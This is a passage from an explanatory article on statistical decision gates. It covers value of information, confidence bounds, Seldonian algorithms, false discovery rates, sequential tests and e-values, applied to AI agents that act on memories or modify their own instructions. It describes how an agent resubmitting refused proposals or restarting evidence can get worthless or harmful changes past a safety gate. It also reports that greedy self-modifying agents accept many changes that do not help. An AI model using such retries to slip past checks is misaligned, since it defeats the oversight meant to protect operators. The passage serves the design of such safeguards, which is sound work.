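The median break-even cost was about $3,500, while the mean was about $310,000, because a few programmes had very high values. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, it would be worth running in only three of the 42 cases under this rule. Deducting administrative costs of 24% from the programmes' benefits raised the median to about $15,700 and lowered the mean to about $276,000.

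Unlike a p-value, the A-value depends on the size of a possible mistake. A p-value measures how surprising an estimate would be if the true effect were zero. One study in Kenya had a p-value of 0.377 and a standard error of 1.0, and one in Bangladesh had a p-value of 0.277 and a standard error of 10.6. The Kenyan result was less conclusive by p-value, but the effect in Bangladesh could be much larger in either direction, so the break-even cost was $198,000 for the Bangladeshi study and $30,000 for the Kenyan one.

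The highest value came from a very imprecise study in Nepal, which estimated that monthly consumption fell by $3.88 per $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37.33. Its break-even cost was $6.8 million, more than two-thirds of the cost of the programme. An empirical Bayes analysis, which uses the results of all the studies to estimate a prior, ranked the same study near the bottom. The prior had a mean effect of about $3 and a standard deviation of about $2, and it received 99.7% of the weight in the final estimate for Nepal. Another equally imprecise study would therefore almost never have changed the decision.

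The disagreement is about which effects to consider possible. The theory behind the A-value requires effects of at least 0.76 standard errors to be possible. In Nepal, that means a rise or fall of $28 a month per $100 transferred, or about $340 over the year, which is hard to believe for a cash transfer. The A-value is most useful when no comparable evidence exists, and much less convincing when 41 other studies suggest that such effects do not happen.

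Epanomeritakis and Viviano ran simulations based on the 42 programmes to compare ways of choosing follow-up studies. Choosing by A-value gave the best results when they included administrative costs. Without those costs, it gave the best results for budgets of fewer than 13 studies and did about as well as choosing by p-value for larger budgets. The simulations treated each published estimate, including the one from Nepal, as the true effect. Random error makes published estimates more spread out than the true effects, so treating them as true probably put empirical Bayes at a disadvantage.

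### When waiting is costly

The A-value leaves out any benefits lost while the second study runs, because they depend on the policy's unknown effect. Delay loses whatever good the policy would have done in the meantime, which is nothing if the policy is harmful.

In the server example, suppose a sound change earns its 10 units evenly over ten weeks and the test takes two weeks. A sound change that passes then earns only 8 units, so testing is worth 16.2p − 10 instead of 18p − 10. Testing is now the best choice when the change has a 61.7–95.5% chance of being sound, down from a range of 55.6–97.6%. A change with a 96% chance should now go ahead at once, and one with a 60% chance is no longer worth testing. If the wait used up more than about 7.7 of the 10 units, the test would never be worthwhile. If the server is already faulty, the calculation should also include the damage that a sound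 repair would have prevented during the test.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, give each further medical test a penalty that includes delay and the burden on the patient. Their rule works backwards from the last available test. At each stage, the doctor compares the expected loss from acting now with the penalty for the next test plus the expected loss after seeing its result. Foo and Chang applied this reasoning to existing data on breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. The best point to stop testing varied, and waiting for the most accurate prediction was not always worthwhile.

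Foo and Chang assign testing the same loss whether or not the patient is ill, although delay mainly harms patients who are ill. They also compare average losses across all patients at each stage, so their calculations show when to stop testing a group but may be wrong for an individual.

### A gate for agents that act on memories

Some software agents store information in one session and act on it in later ones, when it may be out of date. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMV-Guard, a gate that decides whether to check such a memory before an agent acts on it. In the paper's example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine documents, it should use the address without checking, because a mistake would be less trouble than a check. If it is about to send something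 valuable, it should confirm the address first. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can give the right answer in both.

Suppose the confidence is calibrated, so the address has a 28% chance of being wrong. Abstaining incurs a loss of 1 unit, and a check incurs a loss of 0.1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. To minimize expected loss, the agent should ship without checking if the loss from a wrong address would be less than about 1.7 units, check if it would be between 1.7 and 20.6, and abstain without checking if it would be more.

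The check loses its value at high stakes because it can be mistaken. Even after it confirms the address, there is a 4.1% chance that the address is wrong. If a mistake means a loss of 30 units, the expected loss from shipping is 1.24, which is more than the loss from abstaining. The agent would therefore not ship whatever the result, so the check has no value. A check that never made mistakes would be worth running at any stakes, provided it cost less than 0.72.

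AMV-Guard combines this calculation with two screens. The loss screen allows an action only if its expected loss exceeds neither a set limit nor the loss from abstaining. The harm-probability screen allows it only if the probability of a loss above that limit is small enough. In the main experiment, the limit was 0.5 and the maximum permitted probability was 5%. With these settings, the agent in the example would ship without checking only if the loss from a wrong address were 0.5 or less. It would check first if the loss were between 0.5 and about 12, and abstain if it were higher.

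The gate then calculates the value of each available check by comparing the expected loss of its best permitted decision now with the average expected loss of its best permitted decision after the check, including the check's cost. Wang and colleagues show that the expected reduction in the proposed action's risk from a check is always zero, because the lower risk after good news and the higher risk after bad news average out to the current risk. A gate that scored checks by this reduction would therefore never run one that had a cost.

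Considering checks one at a time can also miss useful pairs. If an action depends on two doubtful memories, confirming only one may still leave the action too risky, so neither check seems worth making on its own. AMV-Guard therefore looks for useful pairs when no single check is worthwhile. On development data, this raised the share of safe proposals that the gate executed from 17% to 100% and the average cost of checking from 0.06 to 1.21.

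The main experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. An agent stored facts in one session and later proposed an action from memory. In some cases, the researchers secretly changed the environment in between. They ran 640 test cases three times each. The table's first two columns of figures exclude the 40 cases in which the agent's original proposal was itself mistaken.

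| | Harmful actions executed | Cases with an action executed | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

All four gates executed every proposal that was safe from the start. The gate that checked everything still let harmful actions through because some checks were unreliable and it applied neither screen to the results. The version that chose its checks in advance had the same risk estimates as AMV-Guard and also executed nothing harmful. Choosing each check based on earlier results therefore did not make AMV-Guard safer in this test, but it cut the cost of checking by 34%. With two other language models, the cost fell by 42% and 59%, although with one of them AMV-Guard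 executed an action in fewer cases than the version with fixed checks.

These results depend on simulated harms and on checks whose reliability was given to the gate in advance. When the researchers included errors in the agent's planning or its reading of the user's request, 7.0% of cases still ended in harm.

The losses assigned to the actions also affected how often AMV-Guard checked. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the actions and memories the same and changed only the stakes. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It executed no harmful actions at high stakes, but at medium stakes it executed harmful actions in 64.2% of cases, the same rate as a version that ignored the stakes.

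The advantage was smaller in AppWorld, another simulated environment, where the researchers tested only the core of the gate. Executing everything led to harmful actions in 18.9% of cases, and AMV-Guard reduced this to 7.9%. But it executed only 70.5% of the safe proposals, and the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Compared with choosing checks in advance, AMV-Guard cut the cost of checking by 21%. The differences in harm and completed tasks were small for a test with only 100 tasks.

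Calibration made the largest difference. An overconfident gate underestimates the value of testing, and when the gate used the raw confidence recorded with each memory in ToolSandbox, it ran no checks. It executed 99% of the proposals, and 66% of all proposals were harmful actions that it let through. That 66% fell to 3.4% after calibration on a tenth of the training data, and to zero after calibration on all of it.

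## Acting only when a lower confidence bound clears the bar

AMV-Guard depends on calibrated probabilities, but many operators have too few past cases to calibrate them. A gate can instead use an estimate of the action's effect and execute only if the estimate's lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious value, exceeds a set level called the bar. With a bar of zero, the gate executes only when there is strong evidence that acting is better than not acting.

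Suppose engineers try a change on a random sample of servers for a week. They estimate that it gains 3 units compared with no change, and the estimate has a standard error of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 5% of estimates come out more than 1.645 standard errors too high, so

95% lower confidence bound = 3 − 1.645 × 2 = −0.29.

The lower confidence bound is below zero, so the gate abstains because the evidence favours the change but is too weak to act on. If the estimate stayed the same, about 20% more data would lift the bound above zero.

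The probability that the change helps also depends on a prior, so the bound alone does not give it. With a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally likely before the trial, the change has a 93% chance of helping and an expected gain of 3 units. That gain is an expected benefit of 3.06 units minus an expected harm of 0.06. A gate that maximises expected utility would therefore make the change.

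### What the bound guarantees

The guarantee concerns a single decision. If the action's true effect is at or below the bar, the gate executes it with a probability of at most 5%. This is the share of trials in which the gate would make that mistake if the engineers repeated the trial many times on the same change. It rests on four assumptions:

- The estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero.
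- The errors are roughly normal, and the standard error is correct.
- The trial resembles the conditions in which the change will run.
- The engineers fix the bar, the 5% level and the amount of data in advance, and apply the rule once.

If a team checks the bound every day and stops the test as soon as the bound clears zero, a useless change has more than a 5% chance of going ahead.

A change whose true effect is zero has the full 5% chance of passing, while one whose true effect is a loss of 2 units has only a 0.4% chance. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much damage a harmful change does once it passes, and like the guarantee for CIVeX, it doesn't limit the share of executed changes that are harmful. It also doesn't limit how often useful changes are rejected. A change with a true gain of 3 units passes only 44% of the time, and the true gain has to be about 5 units before the chance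 reaches 80%.

An operator can also move the bar. With the bar at −1, the change in the example would go ahead, but the guarantee would then protect only against changes that lose at least 1 unit. Setting the bar above zero can ensure that the gain covers the cost of making the change.

### Testing a new policy on old records

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. Trying a new policy can be costly or dangerous, but the operator often has records from the old one. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes how to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance from those records.

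The basic technique reweights the records to match the new policy's behaviour. If the old policy restarted a stalled server 20% of the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time, each recorded restart counts four times and each recorded decision not to restart counts a quarter. Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply, so a record of ten restarts in a row would count about a million times. When the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took, a few records carry most of the weight, which makes the estimate very uncertain and the bound low.

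*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, also published by the same researchers in 2015, uses this approach to select a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the old policy's, and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. The paper also proposes running the algorithm repeatedly. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the error probability over k runs from 2δ to kδ. For ten runs at 5% each, the limit is therefore 50%.

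Seldonian algorithms extend the method from performance to other requirements, such as safety and fairness. Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, presented the general framework, which takes its name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer defines a measure g that is above zero when the system's behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

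Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to find the most promising solution.
3. In the safety test, it uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

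The safety test needs the second part of the data because a search tends to pick candidates whose estimates are high by chance. Suppose the algorithm compares 100 server changes that all have a true effect of zero, each with a standard error of 2. The highest estimate will be around 5, with a lower bound of around 1.7, so a useless change appears to clear the bar. On fresh data, the same change has a 5% chance of passing. The safety test's guarantee therefore holds however the algorithm chose its candidate.

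In one experiment, the researchers used data from 43,303 students to predict grade averages, first with three standard algorithms: linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. They measured how much each algorithm overpredicted grades, and the average errors differed between male and female students, according to a UMass overview. Such a difference could disadvantage one group if a university used the predictions to filter applications. Thomas and colleagues report that the Seldonian algorithms in their experiments prevented the kinds of undesirable behaviour that standard algorithms had caused.

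Suppose the designer allows men's grades to be overpredicted by at most 0.10 points relative to women's. A candidate has a difference of 0.06 on the held-out students, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% upper bound is 0.06 + 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.109, so the candidate fails the safety test and the algorithm returns no solution. With four times as many held-out students and the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.015 and the bound 0.085, so the candidate would pass.

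"No Solution Found" is an abstention. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that the framework needs this option because the data may be too sparse for any algorithm to meet the requirement. An operator can then fall back on the existing system, if there is one. But that system may not meet the requirement either, so using it may continue the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent. Some applications have no acceptable fallback.

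An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the definition. The designer has to discourage this by giving that output a low utility in the objective. The guarantee covers only false executions, so an operator should also check how often the algorithm returns a solution when a good one exists.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same steps to training language models on people's preferences. After candidate selection, a safety test uses held-out data to compute an upper bound on the candidate model's unsafe behaviour. The model can pass and still be unsafe if the safety score misses a kind of harm or if users ask questions unlike those in the test data.

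*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing solution that another algorithm trained. An operator could still run the safety test on that existing solution, but a failed test would only rule it out, not make it safer.

Methods that learn from logged data often use a related idea called pessimism. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, usually because few records include it. A pessimistic learner ranks the actions by lower bounds instead. Suppose one action gained an average of 5 units in 400 records, with a standard error of 0.2, and another gained an average of 7 in four records, with a standard error of 2. Their lower bounds are 4.7 and 3.7, so the learner chooses the first. The second may be better, but the records alone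 are not enough to tell. Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, a pessimistic learner normally returns a policy even when all the lower bounds are poor.

### What a 5% test implies about losses

Acting only when a 95% lower bound is above zero is equivalent to a one-sided hypothesis test at the 5% level. Economists who study how to choose treatments object that such tests give far too little weight to missed benefits. Many of them favour the empirical success rule, which chooses whichever treatment did better in the trial, however small the margin. Herbert Simon argued for this rule in 1945 for cases where somebody has to decide at once, according to *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014).

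The table compares the two rules for a trial with a standard error of 2. The average loss is the size of the effect multiplied by the probability of the wrong decision.

| True effect | Bound rule executes | Success rule executes | Average loss, bound rule | Average loss, success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4% | 16% | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 26% | 84% | 1.48 | 0.32 |
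| 3 | 44% | 93% | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The bound rule's average loss peaks at about 1.67 units when a change is useful and never exceeds 0.0164 units when it is harmful. By the general result in Tetenov (2012), *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, the rule is therefore the best choice under minimax regret only for a planner who weighs harm from acting about 102 times as heavily as forgone benefit. For a 1% test, the weight is about 970. A planner who instead averaged over a flat prior would still need a weight of about 80 to justify a 5% test.

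These weights multiply the size of the harm, which the calculation already includes. If all false executions counted equally regardless of size, and all missed benefits did too, the weight for a 5% test would be 19. In the original server example, where a faulty change always loses nine times what a sound one gains, the same calculation gives a 10% test. According to Tetenov, a planner who counts each unit of harm three times should use a 34% test.

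*Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) uses a hypothetical medical example to show how lopsided the usual error rates can be. Patients with a certain cancer survive for an average of one year under the standard treatment. A new treatment will change this to either four months or five years. Researchers compare the two in a trial with the conventional 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better.

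If the new treatment is worse, the average loss is 5% of eight months, or about 12 days of life per patient. If it is better, the average loss is 20% of four years, or nearly ten months. Swapping the two error rates would raise the first loss to about seven weeks and reduce the second to about ten weeks, so the larger loss would be a quarter of what it was. The example is hypothetical and has only two possible outcomes.

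Manski also describes a comparison he and Tetenov made for trials with two groups of 145 patients, where treatment either succeeds or fails. Choosing a treatment by a conventional 5% test lowered the average success rate by as much as 5 percentage points compared with always choosing the better one. The largest average loss with the empirical success rule was 1 point. The test did worst when the new treatment raised the success rate by about 8 points, because it then missed the improvement about 60% of the time.

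Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, further objects that hypothesis tests allow more missed benefits than false executions without a stated justification, that they ignore the size of the losses, and that standard testing theory handles only two treatments at a time. The third problem would also affect an agent choosing among several repairs.

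### Reasons to keep the bound

Other people may depend on the way a system works now. If a change makes it worse, they are harmed by a risk they never agreed to take, whereas a missed improvement leaves them no worse off. This is a reason to give harm some extra weight. But with the threefold weight in Tetenov's example and the matching 34% test, the lower bound in the server example would be about 2.2, and the gate would execute. A weight of 102 needs a much stronger justification. The argument also fails when the status quo is itself harmful, as on the server with an unrepaired fault.

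Like the empirical success rule, a lower confidence bound needs no prior, but it is safer when most proposals are bad. Suppose the effects of proposed changes average −4 units, with a standard deviation of 2. If a change has an estimated effect of 3 units with a standard error of 2, its posterior mean is −0.5, so the gate should refuse it. The success rule and a gate with a flat prior would both execute it.

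Bad proposals may be common because the people who make them profit from approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) analyses a company that knows whether its product is good and a regulator that does not. The regulator announces a test, the company decides whether to pay for a trial, and the regulator approves the product if it passes. If the trial costs c and approval is worth b, a company with a worthless product will run the trial only if its chance of approval exceeds c/b. The regulator can make such trials unprofitable by setting the test level just below c/b, which deters companies with bad products while those with good products still apply because they have a better chance of passing.

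Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates this level for the last stage of drug trials. An average trial costs $119.2 million and approval is worth about $802 million, so the level is 119.2/802, or 14.9%. Tetenov had no direct figure for profits, so the $802 million is average research spending per approved drug, which other research had found to be about the same. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times the average, which lowers the level to 2.7%. A 5% test is therefore stricter than deterrence requires for an average drug. But a company that expected top-tenth sales from a worthless drug would still run the trial, because a 5% chance of gaining $4.4 billion is worth about $220 million on average, more than the trial costs.

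The argument assumes that the regulator commits to the test in advance and knows the company's costs and benefits. The level c/b also suits a regulator who is extremely pessimistic about proposals, since the best test approaches this level as the share of bad proposals in the prior approaches 100%. A regulator with a less pessimistic prior would set a looser test and accept some slightly harmful products to approve more good ones.

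Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend this reasoning to studies that test several treatments. They regard the weights of 102 and 970 as too extreme to explain conventional tests when nobody responds to incentives, and instead derive the test level from the researcher's costs and benefits. A larger, more expensive study should then face a less strict test, because otherwise the researcher may not find it worth running. Conventional practice uses the same 5% level for small and large studies.

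This defence of strict tests applies well to a software supplier that pays for its own trials. It applies less well to a language-model agent, which can produce another proposal for almost nothing. The significance level needed to deter the agent is therefore close to zero, and a test that strict would refuse nearly every proposal. Deterrence also works only if the proposer can tell which of its proposals are bad and the cost of submitting them affects what it submits.

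### When minimax regret is the more cautious rule

The bound rule is usually more cautious than minimax regret, but it can be less cautious. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine whether a rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that planners would still want to follow it once they have seen the data.

Their main example is a trial in which a coin flip assigns each patient to the old or the new treatment. For this design, the minimax-regret rule chooses the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment, a surplus of 100, and 99 of 100 recover on the new one, a surplus of 98. The rule keeps the old treatment, although its success rate is 55% and the new treatment's is 99%. The lower confidence bound on the improvement is about 41 percentage points, so a gate based on that bound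 would adopt the new treatment.

The rule is designed to limit the worst average loss over all the trials that could have happened. That worst case occurs when the treatments differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. Lim and Park show that every prior that justifies the rule in this way allows only differences of that size. After a trial that found a difference of 44 points with a standard error of about 2, hardly anybody would believe the true difference must be that small.

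Coin flips would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, but a smaller imbalance can have the same effect. Suppose 470 of 475 patients recover with the new treatment and 499 of 525 with the old one. The surpluses are 465 and 473, so the rule again keeps the old treatment, even though the lower bound on the improvement is 2.2 percentage points. Coin flips make the new treatment's group at least this small in about 6% of trials with 1,000 patients. Lim and Park likewise found in simulations that such disagreements are not negligible, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. The problem does not arise in the trials that Manski and Tetenov analysed, because both groups are the same size and comparing surpluses is then the same as comparing success rates.

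A similar conflict can arise when a planner combines studies from different places. Lim and Park consider two studies, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the first may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2 units, and in the second by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study and follows the more relevant second one. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, even though subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the full 2 units from the first estimate still leaves a gain of 1.04.

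Both the bound rule and minimax regret provide guarantees about a procedure. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) explains that worst-case regret describes the average loss over many possible samples and doesn't tell a policymaker how good the recommendation from one particular sample is. A planner may therefore have good reason to depart from either rule after seeing the data. When minimax regret and a conventional test differ in how cautious they are, Lim and Park blame the more cautious one. They blame the test when it is more cautious because minimax regret is already a pessimistic criterion.

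They propose that planners decide, before seeing the data, how they will reason from it, and then use the decision rule that follows. One version, which builds on work by Manski, computes a confidence interval and then minimises the largest regret within it. In the server example, the 90% interval runs from −0.29 to 6.29. Within that range, executing could lose at most 0.29 units and refusing could forgo up to 6.29, so the gate should execute. Planners who weigh harm more heavily than forgone benefit can multiply the 0.29 by that weight, and would refuse only if the weight exceeded about 22.

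## Repeated checks and many proposals

The 5% guarantee of a lower confidence bound covers only one decision about one change. An agent can make thousands of proposals and resubmit any that are refused. Both practices let more harmful actions through, even if each test works as intended.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes. Ten are good, and the other 990 have true effects just below zero, so each has almost the full 5% chance of passing. About 50 of them pass, along with 9 of the 10 good ones. The gate has kept to its 5% error rate, but about 85% of the changes it executes are harmful.

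| Probability | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful proposal goes ahead | 50 / 990 | 5% |
| A proposal is harmful and goes ahead | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| An executed change is harmful | 50 / 59 | 85% |

The confidence bound limits the probability in the top row, which is conditional on the proposal being harmful. Rovai's guarantee for CIVeX limits the joint probability in the middle row. Operators usually care about the bottom row, which also depends on the mix of proposals. If a share h of all proposals is harmful, and the gate passes a share α of the harmful ones and a share w of the good ones, then

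share of executed changes that are harmful = hα / [hα + (1 − h)w].

This share counts errors without measuring their size. In the example, the 50 harmful changes do almost no damage because their effects are close to zero. If each of the 990 lost 2 units, and the estimates had a standard error of 2, only about four would pass. Nearly a third of the executed changes would then be harmful, but they would lose about 8 units in total, while the nine good ones would gain about 53.

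### Controlling the false discovery rate

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a way to limit the share in the bottom row. The false discovery rate is the average share of executed proposals that are false executions, where a batch with no executions counts as zero. To keep it at or below a level q for a batch of m proposals, the gate takes four steps:

1. It computes a p-value for each proposal.
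2. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m.
4. It executes the k proposals with the smallest p-values and refuses the rest.

If all m proposals were worthless, about kq of them would have p-values below kq/m by chance, which is a fraction q of the k proposals that the gate executes.

Suppose ten proposals have p-values of 0.2%, 0.9%, 2.6%, 4.5% and six values above 20%, and q is 10%. The limits are then 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, so the gate executes the first three. Testing each proposal at 5% would have allowed four. Dividing the 10% equally among the ten tests, which limits the chance of even one false execution to 10%, would have allowed two.

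With q at 10%, the cutoff in the example of 1,000 changes is about 0.04%. The gate executes three or four changes and misses about two-thirds of the good ones. To get back to executing nine of the ten good changes, it would need about 2.2 times as much data on each proposal.

The procedure needs all the p-values at once, and its guarantee assumes that they are independent or related only in certain ways. An agent that makes one proposal at a time, using each result to choose the next, meets neither condition.

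### The best of ten worthless changes

Testing many changes can cause errors even if the agent proposes only one of them. Suppose it tries ten changes that have no effect and proposes the one with the best result. The chance that at least one of the ten clears a 5% bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The best of the ten estimates is also too high by 1.54 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2, the proposed change would appear to gain about 3 units on average.

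Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which the best-looking of three worthless options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. This overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the option that looks best is then often the best one. The original figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, but the corrected figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) show the same pattern.

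One remedy is to test the selected proposal on fresh data, as Seldonian algorithms do. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the current model, an image classifier, at three learning rates and picked the copy that did best on development data. That copy was 0.43 percentage points more accurate than the current model on the development data but 0.02 points less accurate on 25,000 fresh draws from another set of images, so their gate kept the current model.

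If no fresh data are available, the gate can require stronger evidence. Testing each of the ten changes at 0.5% brings the chance of passing any worthless change back down to about 5%. But a change with a true gain of 3 units and a standard error of 2 then passes only 14% of the time, down from 44%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each result towards the planner's prior expectation. If the effects of such changes average zero with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6. If the prior is accurate, the gate needs no further correction for the number of options.

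### Trying again until a change passes

An agent that collects fresh data after each refusal and starts over will eventually get a worthless change accepted. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance is 40% within ten attempts and 90% within 45. If the agent adds the new data to the old, the chance of error grows more slowly because successive tests share data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives the classical figures for medical trials. Ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. A significance threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%, but the researchers must plan the number and timing of the looks in advance. With no limit on the number of looks, the chance of a false positive rises towards 100%.

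Even one extra test makes a worthless change more likely to pass. If a team always extends a failed trial by 20% and tests again, the chance rises from 5% to 6.7%.

Banning retries would be safe but wasteful, since the gate often abstains only because it has too little data. Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the gate check the evidence after every result. The server test passes 90% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. A pass is therefore nine times more likely if the change is sound than if it is faulty, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 9 and a failure a ratio of 1/9. The gate multiplies these ratios as the results come in.

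Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of executing a faulty change and a 10% chance of rejecting a sound one. Wald's boundaries are then

- execute at (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90,
- reject at 0.10 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.10.

The ratio is 81 when passes lead failures by two and 729 when they lead by three. It falls to 0.11 when failures lead by one and 0.01 when they lead by two. The gate therefore executes the change once passes lead by three and rejects it once failures lead by two.

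The last result usually takes the ratio well past the boundary, so the actual error rates are only 0.14% and 1.2%. The gate needs an average of 3.7 tests for a sound change and 2.5 for a faulty one. A plan with a fixed number of tests would need about six to be as accurate. However, Wald's boundaries don't account for the loss from each test. With a loss of 1 unit per test and an 80% prior, a lead of two passes would be enough.

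Multiplying the ratios assumes that each test provides new evidence. If the agent passes an identical check three times, multiplication gives 729, but the evidence supports only the ratio of 9 from a single pass.

### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping point

Wald's test requires the operator to know how often sound and faulty changes pass. E-values work with less information. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the action is worthless. One way to build it is to bet. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new result being favourable, at odds that would be fair if the action did nothing. If E_t is the gate's money after t results, then for a worthless action

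Pr(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality. A gate that executes once it has 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of executing a worthless action, no matter how often it checks or when it stops. Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value. For a faulty change, each test has a 10% chance of multiplying the ratio by 9 and a 90% chance of multiplying it by 1/9, so the expected multiplier is 1.

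A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes this as moving the words "for all t" inside the probability statement, where t is the sample size. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct such sequences without assuming normal errors.

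An interval that allows for repeated checks is wider than an ordinary one. A common version for normal data extends at least 3.0 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Excluding zero with the same estimate therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data.

These methods make retries safe only if the gate keeps the evidence from earlier attempts. A change that ended its last attempt with 0.3 units should resume at 0.3. If it restarts at 1, each attempt brings a new 5% chance of error. Wu and colleagues likewise require their gate to count failed and interrupted attempts, so that a restart cannot reset the count.

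### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents rewrite their own instructions and keep the changes that work. They face all of these problems at once, because they make many proposals, choose among noisy results and often reuse the same test questions. They usually follow a greedy rule, keeping any change that raises their score.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on three small language models solving school mathematics problems. When no large improvement was available, the greedy agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes did not improve accuracy on fresh questions, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

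The PACE gate compares the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so the total passes 20 after eight straight wins, or after ten wins and one loss. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run when there was little to gain. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, PACE accepted only that one. PACE gained 14 points when the planted improvement was smaller, compared with 18 for the greedy rule.

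PACE's guarantee applies to each change separately, so PACE could accept about five of 100 worthless changes. Wu and colleagues instead limit the chance that a whole run contains any false acceptance, which they define as accepting a change that brings no improvement. If that limit is δ, the kth test gets a significance level of δ/[k(k + 1)]. For a limit of 5%, the levels are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, down to 0.045% for the tenth test. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the run continues.

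This schedule makes later improvements hard to accept. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a useful change had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 5% chance at the level used for the tenth test. In their simulations of four settings, the schedule led to false acceptances in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4–4.0% when every change was tested at the 5% level. But it also led to lower final utility and higher testing costs in all four settings. At least 98.7% of the reduction in errors came from runs whose only false acceptances were changes with no effect, so the schedule rejected useful changes mainly to avoid accepting harmless ones.

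*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) adapts false discovery control to proposals that arrive one at a time. Its gate, TRUST, applies a more lenient test after each acceptance, because one more error would then be a smaller share of the accepted changes. With an error budget of 30% over 30 rounds, the default significance level is 1% before any acceptance, 2% after one and 3% after two. A language model can assign more of the budget to changes it considers promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly, because the model cannot exceed the total budget.

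Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two language models, running each combination five times. The table shows the average results across the six combinations. It includes the less strict of two versions of the gate by Wu and colleagues.

| | Accepted changes that did not help | Improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
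| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |

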